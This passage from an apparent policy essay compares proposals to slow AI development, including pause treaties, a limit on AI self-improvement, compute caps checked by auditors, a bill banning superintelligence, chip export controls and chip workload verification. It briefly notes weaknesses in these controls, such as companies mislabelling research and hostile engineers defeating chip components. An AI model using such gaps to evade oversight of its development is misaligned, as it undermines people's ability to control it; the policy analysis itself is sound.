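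They also argue that defence cannot replace a halt. Some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may always take fewer resources than protecting against them. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers may get the better AI first. Buterin can accept the second point, since it is a reason to give defenders more time, but he and they disagree on the first. If no defence can withstand a superintelligence, a pause of a year or two only postpones the disaster, and people would need a pause that lasts until they can align the superintelligence.

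Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet want such a treaty. The public may be more willing. An Associated Press-NORC poll in October 2026 found that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly, according to *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026). This is better evidence of public opinion than the polls of Buterin's followers, but it doesn't show whom people would trust to slow AI.

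### Speed limits for companies

Amodei opposes a pause and wants a legal limit on how fast AI can improve itself. The developer of any new frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to make future frontier models more capable, and a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary 14-day wait, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

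For d/acc, the rule has the advantage of restraining the feedback that could turn a small lead into a permanent one. The leading company would lose some of the benefit of having the best model, and its rivals would have more time to catch up. But the company could still use the model for any other purpose, including selling it to an army.

But the delay would be short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. He estimates that a 14-day wait would delay them by two and four weeks, respectively. These figures are medians from a very uncertain model.

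Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, says he can hardly describe how inadequate the 14-day offer is. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach dangerous ability. Even if each wait delayed progress by the full 14 days, the total delay would be 84 days. It could be less, because a company keeps working with its previous model while it waits for permission to use the new one.

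Lifland wants American developers to pause as soon as possible and use the pause to negotiate with China. He would resume, slowly, only if China seemed determined to race. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and America's lead is much shorter than that. Amodei answers that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. They disagree partly about China's intentions, but Amodei also thinks careful companies can build AI safely without such a long delay.

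Larsen and Dean (2026), Lifland's colleagues at the AI Futures Project, have a plan that would slow AI more without stopping it. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, they propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power, that an independent auditor check these disclosures, and that a cap limit the share used to make AI more capable. They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period of very fast AI self-improvement, by a year. They don't expect this to be enough, and would use the year to prepare a lasting agreement.

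In one illustration, capabilities research falls from 64% of a company's computing power to 19%, and the share serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. This is attractive from d/acc's point of view because the public would get more AI while companies raced less. The auditor would learn much about each company but would have no power to shut down its systems. A company could still mislabel its research, since improving a product for customers and improving the model are often the same work.

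### A ban and a new department

The most drastic proposal in the US Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level department had rules and reviews in place, and would ban superintelligence permanently. Companies that broke the law would face the "corporate death penalty", and individuals could be sentenced to up to 20 years in prison.

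The definition in Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covers any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. Read strictly, it might include models already on sale in 2026. The definition avoids SB 1047's mistake of tying the law to training costs, but it leaves officials to decide which systems count.

Those officials would have a lot of power, because the department would monitor frontier AI at every stage of its life and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities. Its head would presumably answer to the president, and the expert board would only advise. A president who wanted obedient military AI could press the department to approve one friendly contractor and delay the others. The ban covers any "person or entity", and courts might have to decide whether that includes the armed forces. The bill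 guards against loss of control more strongly than anything Amodei proposes, at least inside the United States. Its effect on centralized control depends on whether Congress gives the department independent leaders and lets courts review its decisions.

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence would make international agreements a goal of American policy. The ban would need them, since it would not bind developers in other countries. Cappelletti (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, that the bill has little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI.

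### Chip controls for one side

The United States already controls chips, but only to slow other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

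BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, says the rule closes a gap that let foreign companies rent computing power from data centres abroad without importing chips. Buterin objects to such controls because they assume "we trust our side, but not the other side". He would rather limit everyone equally. The rule may reduce the number of careless developers near the frontier and lengthen the American lead. But it doesn't slow American companies, and it gives China another reason to doubt an American offer of mutual restraint.

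Even so, the rule is some evidence that chips are a practical place to intervene. A government can trace them because few companies make them. Those companies could build Buterin's component into their chips if Washington and Beijing both wanted it, but if China had to make its own chips, it could more easily leave the component out.

### Checking what a chip computes

A fairer agreement would need a way for each side to check the other. Researchers are working on tools that would tell whether a data centre is training a new model or only running an existing one. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, reports in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that these tools aren't ready. Today, a treaty to pause training would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres turn back on.

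Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to chips, because nobody can check a chip remotely without knowing where it is, and its owner could refuse to install new software on it. Buterin's component only has to recognize three signatures, which is an easier task. But it would have to resist engineers from a hostile state who could take apart thousands of chips with no time pressure, and it can't distinguish processing a hospital's scans from training a superintelligence.

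Verification tools could spare a hospital from restrictions meant for dangerous computations, but somebody would have to decide which computations are dangerous and learn enough about everyone's work to enforce that decision. A tool that reported only whether a computer was training a model would reveal much less than one that showed inspectors the data, and two rival governments could each build their own and compare the results. Researchers who want a treaty to protect people from both misaligned AI and centralized control have reason to aim for this more limited kind of tool, even if it catches fewer violations.
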